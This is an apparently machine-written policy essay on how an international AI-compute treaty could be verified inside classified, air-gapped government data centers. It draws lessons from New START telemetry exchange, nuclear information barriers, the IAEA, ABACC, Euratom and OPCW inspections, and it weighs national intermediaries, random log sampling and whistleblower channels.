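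In practice, the exchange was small and slow. From 2012 to 2019, the Bilateral Consultative Commission agreed each year to exchange recordings of one launch per country from the previous year. Its 2019 decision came on April 11 and delivery could take another 60 days, so a recording of a flight on January 1, 2018 could have arrived 525 days after the flight.

Negotiators could copy much of this for chip logs. They could define a log to include hashes and running times but no code, data or weights. Both countries could hand over their disks on the same day, with an exact description of the format and a promise not to publish the contents. Security officers would have less reason to suspect a disk if they had agreed on every field beforehand.

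In the missile exchange, the sender had to leave the broadcast unencrypted, so the other country could try to receive it with its own antennas and compare the result with the sender's recording. An air-gapped classified region lacks this safeguard because it broadcasts nothing that a rival could use to check a log.

Letting the sender choose what to share would also make a chip exchange nearly useless. The other side can often observe a missile launch, even if it never gets the recording. But if the owner of the example region could choose which week's log to share, it would never choose a week with forbidden training.

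The verifier could choose weeks at random instead. If a forbidden run fills four weeks of the year, one randomly chosen week has a 4 in 52 chance, or about 8 percent, of exposing it. To reach 90 percent, the verifier would need logs from 23 weeks, assuming the logs are true. The owner should commit to every week's log before learning which weeks the verifier has chosen.

### How the exchange ended

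According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), New START entered into force on February 5, 2011, and the United States and Russia extended it for five years in 2021. Russia refused an American inspection in August 2022 and announced in February 2023 that it was suspending the treaty. The United States considered the suspension legally invalid.

The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) explains why the United States stopped sharing telemetry too. The two countries had to agree each year on how many launches to share telemetry from, and Russia refused to meet in the commission where they would have set the number. Without an agreement, the treaty did not require the United States to provide any telemetry. The United States also stopped notifying Russia of the status and location of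 missiles and launchers. Until then, the two sides had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, according to the Arms Control Association.

An exchange of chip logs shouldn't need new consent every year. The treaty could set a default, such as four randomly chosen weeks per year, that applies until both sides agree to change it. A government could still refuse to send the disk of logs, but it would have to break a rule openly rather than decline to attend a meeting.

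The United States and Russia both said they were still observing New START's numerical limits after 2023, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). The treaty expired in February 2026. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that six months later, Russia had offered to keep the main limits for a time, the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, and the two were not discussing the matter. Satellites can still photograph missile silos and submarine bases when an arrangement like this one collapses, but photographs of a data center don't show the work inside it.

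### Detectors that show only yes or no

Inspectors sometimes need to measure an object whose design is secret. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and the two had identical first stages, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*. A crude measurement of neutrons was enough for inspectors to tell them apart. START also had procedures for using radiation detectors, including at weapons storage areas, according to a U.S. Department of Defense list of agreements.

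A more detailed measurement could confirm that a container holds a real warhead, but it would also reveal how the warhead is built. An information barrier solves this by placing hardware and software between the detector and the display. The detector takes the full measurement, a computer compares it with agreed criteria, and the inspector sees only a green or a red light.

The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such equipment under the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. They wanted the agency to monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons while it still had a classified shape. They combined neutron and gamma-ray detectors to check that a container held plutonium, that the plutonium had a weapons-grade mix of isotopes, and that there was more than an agreed amount of it. American laboratories demonstrated a prototype to Russian visitors in 2000, and Russian scientists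 later built one of their own. The initiative produced workable technology and much of a model agreement, but neither country used them to put classified plutonium under IAEA monitoring.

Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007 to find out whether a state without nuclear weapons could help verify dismantlement without learning weapon secrets. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear power and Britain sending the inspectors. Radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium, and a jointly developed information barrier indicated whether the cobalt was present. The partners later built a version to recognize weapons-grade plutonium.

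Both projects had trouble getting the two sides to trust the equipment. The host country fears that a foreign device will record secrets, so it wants to supply the device or at least examine it, and it won't let the inspectors take the device home after measuring a warhead. The inspectors fear that a device the host has handled will show a pass no matter what is in the container.

One remedy is to make several identical devices and let the inspectors choose among them at random. Suppose the host supplies ten, and the inspectors use one on the warhead and take four others home to dismantle. A host that rigs all ten will be caught if the inspectors can recognize the change. Its best strategy is to rig two, which gives it only an 11 percent chance that the inspectors use a rigged device and take home four that are not rigged.

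The same lottery could select the recorder in a classified region or the computers in a sealed room. Its value depends on whether the laboratory can detect tampering, and Cankaya warns that some sabotage of modern chips is nearly impossible to detect. Designers of information barriers can choose old, simple electronics because an information barrier has little to calculate. The computers in a sealed room have to rerun modern AI models, which takes far more complicated hardware, though each side could rely on its own hardware.

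Plutonium also makes the inspectors' task easier because it emits gamma rays at fixed energies that no government can change. A forbidden training run has no such signature, and even the power a chip draws depends on details the owner can alter. Help Net Security makes a similar point about military AI models, whose weights and code give no external sign of how they will behave. It suggests starting with the amount of computing each country uses for military AI, which states could measure and monitor the way they monitor nuclear material.

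A yes-or-no device for chips might therefore work best if it checks a quantity, such as whether any run exceeded 10²⁴ operations. Doubtful results would still be harder to recheck than in nuclear inspections. Nuclear inspectors can put a sealed warhead container in front of another detector, but AI inspectors would need records that the owner has kept of the finished computation.

### Nuclear fuel that inspectors may not follow

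The standard IAEA agreement with a state that has promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, known as INFCIRC/153, contains an exemption for military uses that are not explosive. The usual example is fuel for a submarine's reactor. Paragraph 14 lets the state withdraw nuclear material from inspection on these conditions:

- The state tells the agency about the activity and confirms that it won't use the material for nuclear explosives, or break any earlier promise to use it only peacefully.
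- The two sides agree on the period or circumstances in which inspections will not apply, as far as they can identify them.
- The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the exempt material, and of any exports.
- Inspections resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The agency has to agree to these arrangements, but it doesn't approve the military activity or receive classified information about it. It knows how much uranium has gone to the navy, but not how the reactor works or where the submarine is.

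No state used the exemption in its first fifty years. Brazil and Australia, which both plan nuclear-powered submarines, have since begun talks with the agency about how to apply the clause or its equivalent. The exemption is a concern because some naval reactors burn highly enriched uranium, which is also suitable for bombs, and a government could overstate how much its navy needs. Australia's partner countries plan to deliver complete reactors with welded casings, which would make it very difficult to remove the fuel unnoticed.

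The clause doesn't bind the countries that an AI treaty would need most. The United States and China are recognized nuclear powers, so they accept IAEA inspections only at facilities they volunteer. They sometimes volunteer sensitive material. In 2021, for example, the United States asked the IAEA to consider monitoring plutonium during its disposal in a geological repository. The IAEA has since installed and tested additional cameras and measuring equipment at the American site that will ship the plutonium.

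A similar clause for chips would require a state to report the number and type of its exempt chips and any transfers, and to promise not to use those chips for forbidden training. The number of exempt chips in a single region might be secret, but a government could report one total for all its regions. The United States similarly published its overall New START totals in May 2023 while withholding the detailed data from Russia.

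A promise not to misuse exempt chips would be much harder to check than the same promise about submarine fuel. A government would have to take the uranium out of the reactor and process it to make a bomb, but it could start a forbidden run on exempt chips within minutes, without removing them from their racks. The composition of returned naval fuel also gives some indication of how the reactor used it, while a returned chip has no record of its use unless it kept a log throughout the exemption. A treaty could require such logs and let inspectors read them years later, once the military work was no longer sensitive, but the owner would have to preserve chips that its disposal rules require it to destroy.

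### What 10,000 exempt chips could train

Suppose the whole example region is exempt for 100 days. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, its chips could perform

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 100 × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10²⁵ operations

at full speed, or about 3.5 × 10²⁵ at 40 percent. That is three and a half times the European Union's threshold for systemic risk.

It is well below the largest known training runs. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training computing from public information, put Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Developers rarely publish their own figures, and newer models may have used more. For comparison, a 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*).

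The table shows how long exempt chips would take to reach these amounts if they all worked on one model at 40 percent of their peak speed.

| Training run | 10,000 chips | 93,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations (EU threshold) | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ operations (US order of 2023) | 289 days | 31 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ operations (estimate for Grok 4) | 4 years | 156 days |

An exemption for 10,000 chips would not let a government keep up with the largest companies if they continued to train freely. It could matter much more under a treaty that had stopped such training, because the government would only need to exceed what everyone else was allowed to do. The exempt chips could also achieve more as training methods improved. If the computing needed for a given result halved each year, 10,000 chips could do after three years what would have taken 80,000 at the start.

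Unlike nuclear fuel, which gets used up, chips can keep working. Over a five-year exemption, the example region could perform 6.3 × 10²⁶ operations, more than the estimate for Grok 4. The treaty would therefore have to limit both the number of exempt chips and how long they can run without monitoring.

An idea from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* could provide that limit. The owner of a data center accounts for most of its chips' working hours and shows that too few remain for a violation. The military could then use the remaining hours without explaining them. Over a year, the example region has 10,000 × 8,760 = 87.6 million chip-hours. A cautious verifier would assume that unmonitored chips run at full speed, so 10²⁵ operations would take

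10²⁵ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 3,600) ≈ 2.8 million chip-hours.

The owner could keep about 3 percent of the region's time private and would have to account for the rest. With a limit of 10²⁶, the private share would rise to 32 percent, or about 3,200 chips running all year. That might be enough for many intelligence tasks that use existing models.

The allowance would have to apply to a whole country. Ten regions with separate allowances of 10²⁵ operations each could together perform 10²⁶, and regions connected to the same classified network might be able to share a training run. Owners also shouldn't be able to carry unused hours over to the next year, for the same reason that a signer would want to prevent stockpiling of licenses.

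Any such allowance assumes that military work is mostly separate from frontier training. Hastings-Woodhouse examines a scenario in which the US government takes direct control of developing AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of mental work. The government would then have its strongest claim to a national-security exemption for the chips training the most dangerous model. Her plan for the project includes a team that would develop verification technology, such as controls built into AI chips, and work with other countries on standards. That would give the government a reason to design monitoring into the project before asking for an exemption.

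### Building data centers away from bases

States could reduce the need for exemptions by building large AI data centers away from sensitive military installations. An inspector who visits a data center on a missile base or beside an intelligence headquarters might see aircraft, antennas or staff that have nothing to do with AI. If the data center were on a separate site, the government would have fewer secrets to protect during a visit.

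India similarly separated its inspected and uninspected reactors. Under a 2006 plan, it agreed to open 14 of its 22 reactors to IAEA inspection. The plan also formally accepted that the other eight would remain closed to inspectors, whether for military use or for other reasons.

In the example region, the owner might keep 2,000 chips on a base for urgent intelligence work and move 8,000 to a separate site with full monitoring. At their usual efficiency, the 2,000 chips would need 145 days to reach 10²⁵ operations and about four years to reach 10²⁶. Occasional checks on them could be enough under a treaty limit of 10²⁶, but a limit of 10²⁵ would still require logs or restrictions on how the chips connect to other computers.

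A data center on a separate site would also be easier to monitor from outside. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for hidden data centers by measuring electricity use and taking infrared images, which show the heat from the chips. They note that an owner could disguise how much electricity a data center uses by putting the data center inside a power plant. A large base could partly hide one in the same way, since its other buildings also use power and give off heat. A large increase in capacity is harder to hide if the data center has its own site and power line.

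The best opportunity to prepare a site for inspection is during its construction. The IAEA encourages states to plan for inspection equipment early in a facility's design, and its inspectors have been checking the layout of a Japanese nuclear fuel plant as it is built. Foreign inspectors could examine an empty data center and install seals, cable ducts and network taps before any secret data arrived. The new government data centers that Amazon announced in 2025 could be suitable if officials included the treaty's inspection requirements in the plans before accreditation.

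Putting the chips on a separate site would do little to protect the secrets on them. The 8,000 chips might still process intercepted messages, and the air gap around them would be as strict as before. Some agencies might also refuse to move, because a base gives their data center better physical protection and keeps it close to the people who use it. The owner could make the separate site easier to inspect by reserving it for training on less sensitive data and running the finished models on the base. Data would then mostly move from the less classified site to the more classified one, which is the easier direction.

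## A cleared national body between the region and foreign verifiers

A government that won't show its secrets to a rival's inspectors could have its own officials inspect the region instead. These officials would work for a cleared national intermediary, a body of the inspected state whose staff have clearance to see the raw evidence. They would then pass a limited result to other parties. This removes most of the difficulty of getting evidence across the air gap, but the foreign verifier then depends on the word of the government it is trying to check.

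### From the chips to a signed result

Suppose the example region belongs to the United States, and the intermediary has an office in another secure building. One round of checks could go like this:

1. On Monday the courier brings in a nonce from the foreign verifier and a random number that determines which chips to examine closely.
2. The chips sign their attestation reports. Intermediary staff stationed in the region collect the reports, along with activity logs from the selected chips.
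3. The following Monday, the courier takes this evidence to the intermediary's office. The disk stays top secret the whole way, so nobody has to review it for release.
4. The staff check the reports against known-good values and current revocation data, compare the logs with the owner's training records, and look into anything that doesn't match.
5. They fill in a fixed form, such as: "Week 14: 10,000 chips declared, 10,000 valid reports, no training run above 10²⁴ operations." They add a hash of all the evidence and sign the form with the intermediary's key.
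6. A security officer reads the form and releases it to the foreign verifier.

If the staff need three days, the verifier gets the result ten days after its nonce arrives. The security officer reads a few lines instead of thousands of pages of certificates. In a region with links to a classified network, the result could go abroad the same week.

The signature shows that the form came from the intermediary, and the hash commits the intermediary to one set of evidence. The verifier still has to take it on trust that the region has only 10,000 chips, that the staff ran the tests, and that no one told them what to write.

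### The state as its own witness

The main objection to using a national body as the intermediary is that the state is certifying itself. A leader who can order a forbidden training run can also order the intermediary to report that there wasn't one. Better cryptography doesn't help, because the intermediary holds the signing key. The same problem arises when a state signs its own chip licenses.

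An intermediary is more useful when an agency or contractor breaks the treaty without the leadership's knowledge, because honest officials with full access would have a better chance of noticing than any foreigner. It also makes a deliberate violation harder to hide, because a second organization has to lie too.

Diplomats had this argument in the 1960s, when they negotiated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Western European states wanted to keep their own regional inspectorate, Euratom, and the Soviet Union objected that this amounted to self-inspection. In the settlement, Euratom kept its inspectors and the IAEA gained the right to verify their findings.

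### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) avoids self-certification by having each country inspect the other. According to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), Argentine inspectors visit Brazilian facilities and Brazilian inspectors visit Argentine ones. Each country names two of the four members of the governing commission and half of the 12-member secretariat. The secretariat's two top officials swap roles every year, and another 11 people provide support. The 100 inspectors work in the two countries' nuclear industries, and the secretariat calls them in for particular missions.

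In 2024, ABACC's inspectors carried out 112 inspections, 17 of them unannounced, at about 75 facilities. This took 543 inspector-days, or about seven per facility. ABACC reports 119 inspections for 2025. An AI treaty wouldn't need a bigger organization. Reading chip logs in the example region would take one inspector about a month a year, so 20 such regions would need roughly 400 inspector-days.

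Argentina and Brazil could still agree to overlook each other's violations, so the IAEA checks them both. The *Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (Centre for International Law, 1991) requires the IAEA to verify ABACC's findings, including by taking its own measurements. ABACC sends the IAEA a report on every inspection, and when both want samples of nuclear material, they take them together from the same randomly selected items.

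The agreement also protects secrets. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs. If a state considers a facility's design particularly sensitive, the IAEA examines the documents on the premises of that state or of ABACC, so the state doesn't have to send a copy. The two countries can object to individual IAEA inspectors, but repeated refusals go to the IAEA's board.

The intermediary for a classified region could offer a similar reading room in its own office, where a foreign inspector could examine chip logs without taking a copy or entering the region. But the inspector could not tell whether the logs came from all the region's chips.

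ABACC has some experience with military organizations. It inspects enrichment plants at Aramar, a Brazilian navy site, and ABACC (2025) describes a course on Brazil's enrichment plants that it ran with the navy's technology center for its own and IAEA inspectors. However, if Brazil or Argentina uses nuclear material to power a submarine, the agreement does not give the IAEA classified knowledge of that use, much like the standard military exemption.

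The United States and China would find the ABACC model much harder to copy. Argentina and Brazil had no nuclear weapons to hide, and their presidents had begun visiting each other's nuclear plants several years before ABACC existed. In a US-China version, a Chinese engineer, perhaps one who normally works for a Chinese AI company, would have to inspect an American intelligence agency's data center.

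### Euratom's permanent inspectors

Euratom relies on inspectors who work for none of the inspected states. Under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), the European Commission recruits the inspectors, who report any infringement to it. The Commission can then set a deadline for the member state to correct the problem, and take the state to the European Court of Justice if the state fails to comply.

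The inspectors' right of access is unusually strong. The Commission consults a state before an inspector's first assignment there, but not before later ones. Inspectors have access at all times to all places, data and people involved with the nuclear material, as far as their work requires. A state can have its own officials accompany the inspectors, but the officials must not delay them.

These powers prevent a single member state from certifying its own compliance, because no national government can tell the Commission what to report. But the treaty excludes from these powers any material that a state is processing for defense or has placed in a military establishment, and the European Commission (2025) describes the purpose of its updated reporting rules as the peaceful use of civil nuclear materials. In France, which has nuclear weapons, Euratom inspects civil plants but not the weapons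 program. An AI inspectorate with the same limits could visit every commercial data center in the country but could not enter the example region.

Euratom also depends on a political union whose members already accept a common court. The United States and China have no institution above them that could employ such inspectors.

### Chemical inspections and managed access

The proposed intermediary most closely resembles the national authority that each member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, including the United States and China, must set up. This authority collects declarations from industry and the armed forces and deals with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The OPCW has about 500 staff, and its inspectors visit declared sites to check what the national authorities have reported. These foreign inspections make the declarations believable, because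 the national authority only organizes self-certification.

The convention also lets any member request an inspection of any site in another member's territory, including a military one. No member has ever used this right. If one did, the inspected state could protect its secrets through managed access, a set of methods that the two sides would negotiate on the spot:

- Staff could remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers.
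- Chemical tests could report only whether banned chemicals or their traces were present.
- Inspectors could choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all.
- In exceptional cases, only one or a few of the inspectors could enter a certain area.

A state that gives less than full access has to make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion in some other way. This rule would be worth copying for classified regions, because a state that withheld access to protect secrets would still have to try to offer other evidence. Routine inspections have limits too. An OPCW facility agreement lets the inspected state choose the transport and routes for departing inspectors and requires inspectors to wear badges at all times inside the perimeter.

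Covering equipment works in chemical inspections because a banned substance leaves traces on pipes and floors. In a data center the evidence is in the computers, so an inspector who sees only covered racks and blank screens cannot tell what the computers have been used for. Inspectors may also get in too late, because the inspected state may take up to 108 hours after they reach the country to let them into the site. The example region could perform about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, and its owner could remove a finished model much sooner.

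| Body | Who inspects | Who checks the findings | Main limit on access | Does it solve self-certification? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABACC | Inspectors from the other country | IAEA | No classified knowledge of naval use | Yes, for the plants it can enter |
| Euratom | Employees of the European Commission | IAEA | No access to defense material | Yes, for civil sites |
| Chemical national authority | The state collects its own declarations | OPCW inspectors | Managed access | No, it relies on the OPCW |

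### Devices and re-checks

Both sides could approve a device that signs the result in place of the intermediary's staff. It would accept only chip reports with a valid signature and the foreign nonce, and would compute the result itself, like the sealed computers that rerun AI models. This would prevent the staff from filling in a false form, but the device wouldn't detect undeclared chips.

Foreigners would have to examine the device and its seals, but they could do so without entering the region if the device were in the intermediary's office. Baker and colleagues suggest following IAEA practice, in which inspectors read a device's records on site under the owner's supervision and the owner can open a random sample of devices to look for hidden functions. Aarne and Petrie propose that each bloc build the protective enclosure for the other bloc's chips, because the builder then wants it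 to be as strong as possible. In this case, a Chinese enclosure would protect the American intermediary's device. Aarne and Petrie wouldn't extend the idea to the processor inside, because its maker could plant a flaw and exploit it.

Random re-checks test the intermediary's honesty more directly. As in ABACC's agreement, the intermediary and a foreign inspector could both read the logs of the same randomly chosen chips. But if the foreign side assumes that the intermediary may be lying, it needs as large a sample as it would with no intermediary. In the example region, that is 76 chips a year, the same as for Shavit's logs. If the two sides agreed on only eight chips, the chance of detecting a year-long run of 10²⁵ operations would drop from 90 percent to about 20 percent.

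These re-checks require foreigners to enter the region, or at least a room at its edge. So do reciprocal visits, in which each country's inspectors regularly visit the other's regions. Reciprocity gives both governments a reason to keep admitting inspectors, since a country that turns them away can expect its own to be turned away. It also discourages excessive demands, because a country whose inspectors ask to see inside a server will have to allow the same inspection of its own.

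*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* emphasizes that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that aren't ready. A government that needs a credible intermediary soon may therefore have to admit some foreigners. If it refuses, it may have to wait years for hardware that both sides trust.

### Staff who can report a violation

Staff can leave the region to report violations, so protected whistleblowing doesn't require any foreigner to enter it. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspected state regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the verifier has secured. Employees under surveillance can't rely on encrypted messages, but if all of them go and every visit lasts equally long, the visits don't reveal who reported something.

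An employee may not realize that a project is illegal, so the verifier needs a way to compare what the employee knows with what the state declared. Baker and colleagues suggest putting the declaration on a computer in a supervised room. The employee reads it while representatives of both sides are present but can't see the screen. The verifier takes only a hash, to confirm that the state gave the same declaration elsewhere. In the example region, the hash on the intermediary's weekly form could do this if the evidence included the declaration.

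The effect depends on how many people know. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has a 2 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others:

| People who know | Chance that at least one reports it |
|---|---|
| 10 | 18 percent |
| 50, Oracle's estimate of the operators a new region needs | 64 percent |
| 70, if 20 staff of the intermediary also know | 76 percent |

A government would try to stay in the first row. Wasil and colleagues list secrecy and small organizations as the obvious ways to defeat whistleblowing. The percentages are also optimistic for a classified region, where people chosen by the government for their loyalty may all have the same reason to stay silent. Commercial AI projects have far more potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, excluding Microsoft staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They also warn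 that automation could reduce the number of people an AI project needs.

Verifiers would also struggle to find the right employees. Baker and colleagues propose checking a company's staff list against publications and social media. Many intelligence agency employees have no public record of their work, so the agency could send people who know nothing.

Rewards are another difficulty. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties, and Wasil and colleagues cite three people who shared $83 million after exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer money. Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility of asylum. But if a Chinese or international body offered cleared Americans money and asylum, US counterintelligence officers would have trouble distinguishing the offer from an attempt to recruit spies. American intelligence employees can already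 report wrongdoing to an inspector general or to Congress, but telling a foreign government could be a crime, so a treaty would need domestic laws that made it legal to answer a short list of agreed questions, such as whether a declaration is false.

Interviews use the same building and the same questions, but the interviewer looks for contradictions instead of volunteers. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend better lie detectors because governments could abuse them. The intermediary's staff may be the best people to interview, since their names needn't be secret. A foreign interviewer could ask five of them separately how they had checked the result for week 14 and compare their answers without hearing anything about the region's work.

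### Comparison with foreign intelligence

Intelligence is the only one of these checks that works without the inspected state's consent. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. A country with weak intelligence services could rely on rivals to watch each other, since the United States and China each have a strong incentive to expose the other's cheating.

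Intelligence would be most useful for checking facts visible outside the example region's air gap, such as the number of chips the intermediary reports. Wasil and colleagues suggest customs records and financial transactions as sources, but point out that a state can evade them by making its own chips or buying through shell companies.

Intelligence is much less likely to reveal what the chips were computing, because the air gap exists to stop that kind of spying. An agency that did find out might keep quiet to protect its source. Even if it made its finding public, other countries couldn't easily check the claim.

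| Check | Must foreigners enter the region? | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Jointly approved device | No, if it is in the intermediary's office | False results based on declared chips |
| Random re-checks | Yes, at least to its edge | False logs |
| Reciprocal visits | Yes | Missing or extra chips, broken seals |
| Whistleblowing | No | Almost any violation, if someone talks |
| Interviews | No | Inconsistent accounts |
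| Foreign intelligence | No | Mostly false figures for chips, power or sites |

Three of the checks keep foreigners out and don't depend on a device, and they are the ones whose reliability nobody can estimate well. A government could offer them first as a sign of good faith, but a rival would be unwise to give up its own large training runs based on them.

### Candidates in the United States

No American body does this job today, but several do parts of it. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency escorts foreign arms control inspectors at US military sites and has sent its own inspectors abroad. It knows how to prepare a secret building for a visit, but it is part of the Defense Department, so it would be certifying its own department's regions.

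The nuclear weapons laboratories have the strongest technical background. They run classified supercomputers and helped develop the information barriers used in measuring secret warheads. But they are also customers for classified AI computing, so they would sometimes have to report on themselves or on the agencies that fund them.

The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community already investigates complaints in secret and reports to both Congress and the intelligence agencies' leadership. The office is more independent than the other candidates, but it isn't set up to examine thousands of chips. A president can also remove an inspector general, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen from other parts of the government at once. A Chinese verifier would probably conclude that the office couldn't contradict the White House for long.

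The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has experience testing AI models but no authority over an intelligence agency's computers. Any of these bodies would need a new law that gave it access to every agency's regions, let it send results to a foreign government, and protected its head from dismissal for an unwelcome finding.

The auditors in the White House accord of September 2026 don't fill this gap. The Associated Press reported that the accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These are voluntary arrangements for companies, and they don't by themselves give an auditor a security clearance or entry to a government agency's region. An auditor that had already examined a company's commercial data centers might still be a useful contractor for the intermediary, if its staff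 could get clearances.

### Candidates in China

Much less is publicly known about how China supervises its classified computing, so any list of candidates is tentative. The National Administration of State Secrets Protection oversees the protection of secrets in government computer systems and would probably have to approve any outgoing message. It shares staff and leadership with a Communist Party secrecy office, so outsiders would hardly consider it independent.

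China also has officials who work with foreign inspectors. Its atomic energy authority deals with the IAEA, and its chemical weapons authority has hosted OPCW inspectors, including at sites where Japan abandoned chemical weapons during the Second World War. Their staff know how to handle declarations and escort inspectors, but these offices have no known role in monitoring AI chips. The armed forces answer to the Party's Central Military Commission, so a civilian ministry might be unable to enter a military cloud region.

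An American verifier in China would have even less information to check the intermediary's results against than a Chinese verifier in the United States, where budgets, contracts and congressional hearings reveal something about classified projects. The same treaty rules could therefore give the two sides unequal assurance, and the United States might ask for more visits to make up the difference.

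The two countries could first test their intermediaries at unclassified government data centers. Each intermediary would issue weekly results, and foreign inspectors with full access would repeat every check. A year-long trial would show how often honest staff make mistakes and how long they take to resolve a mismatch. It would show little about whether the same staff would tell the truth about a secret region, since a state that planned to cheat there would have good reason to report honestly during the trial.
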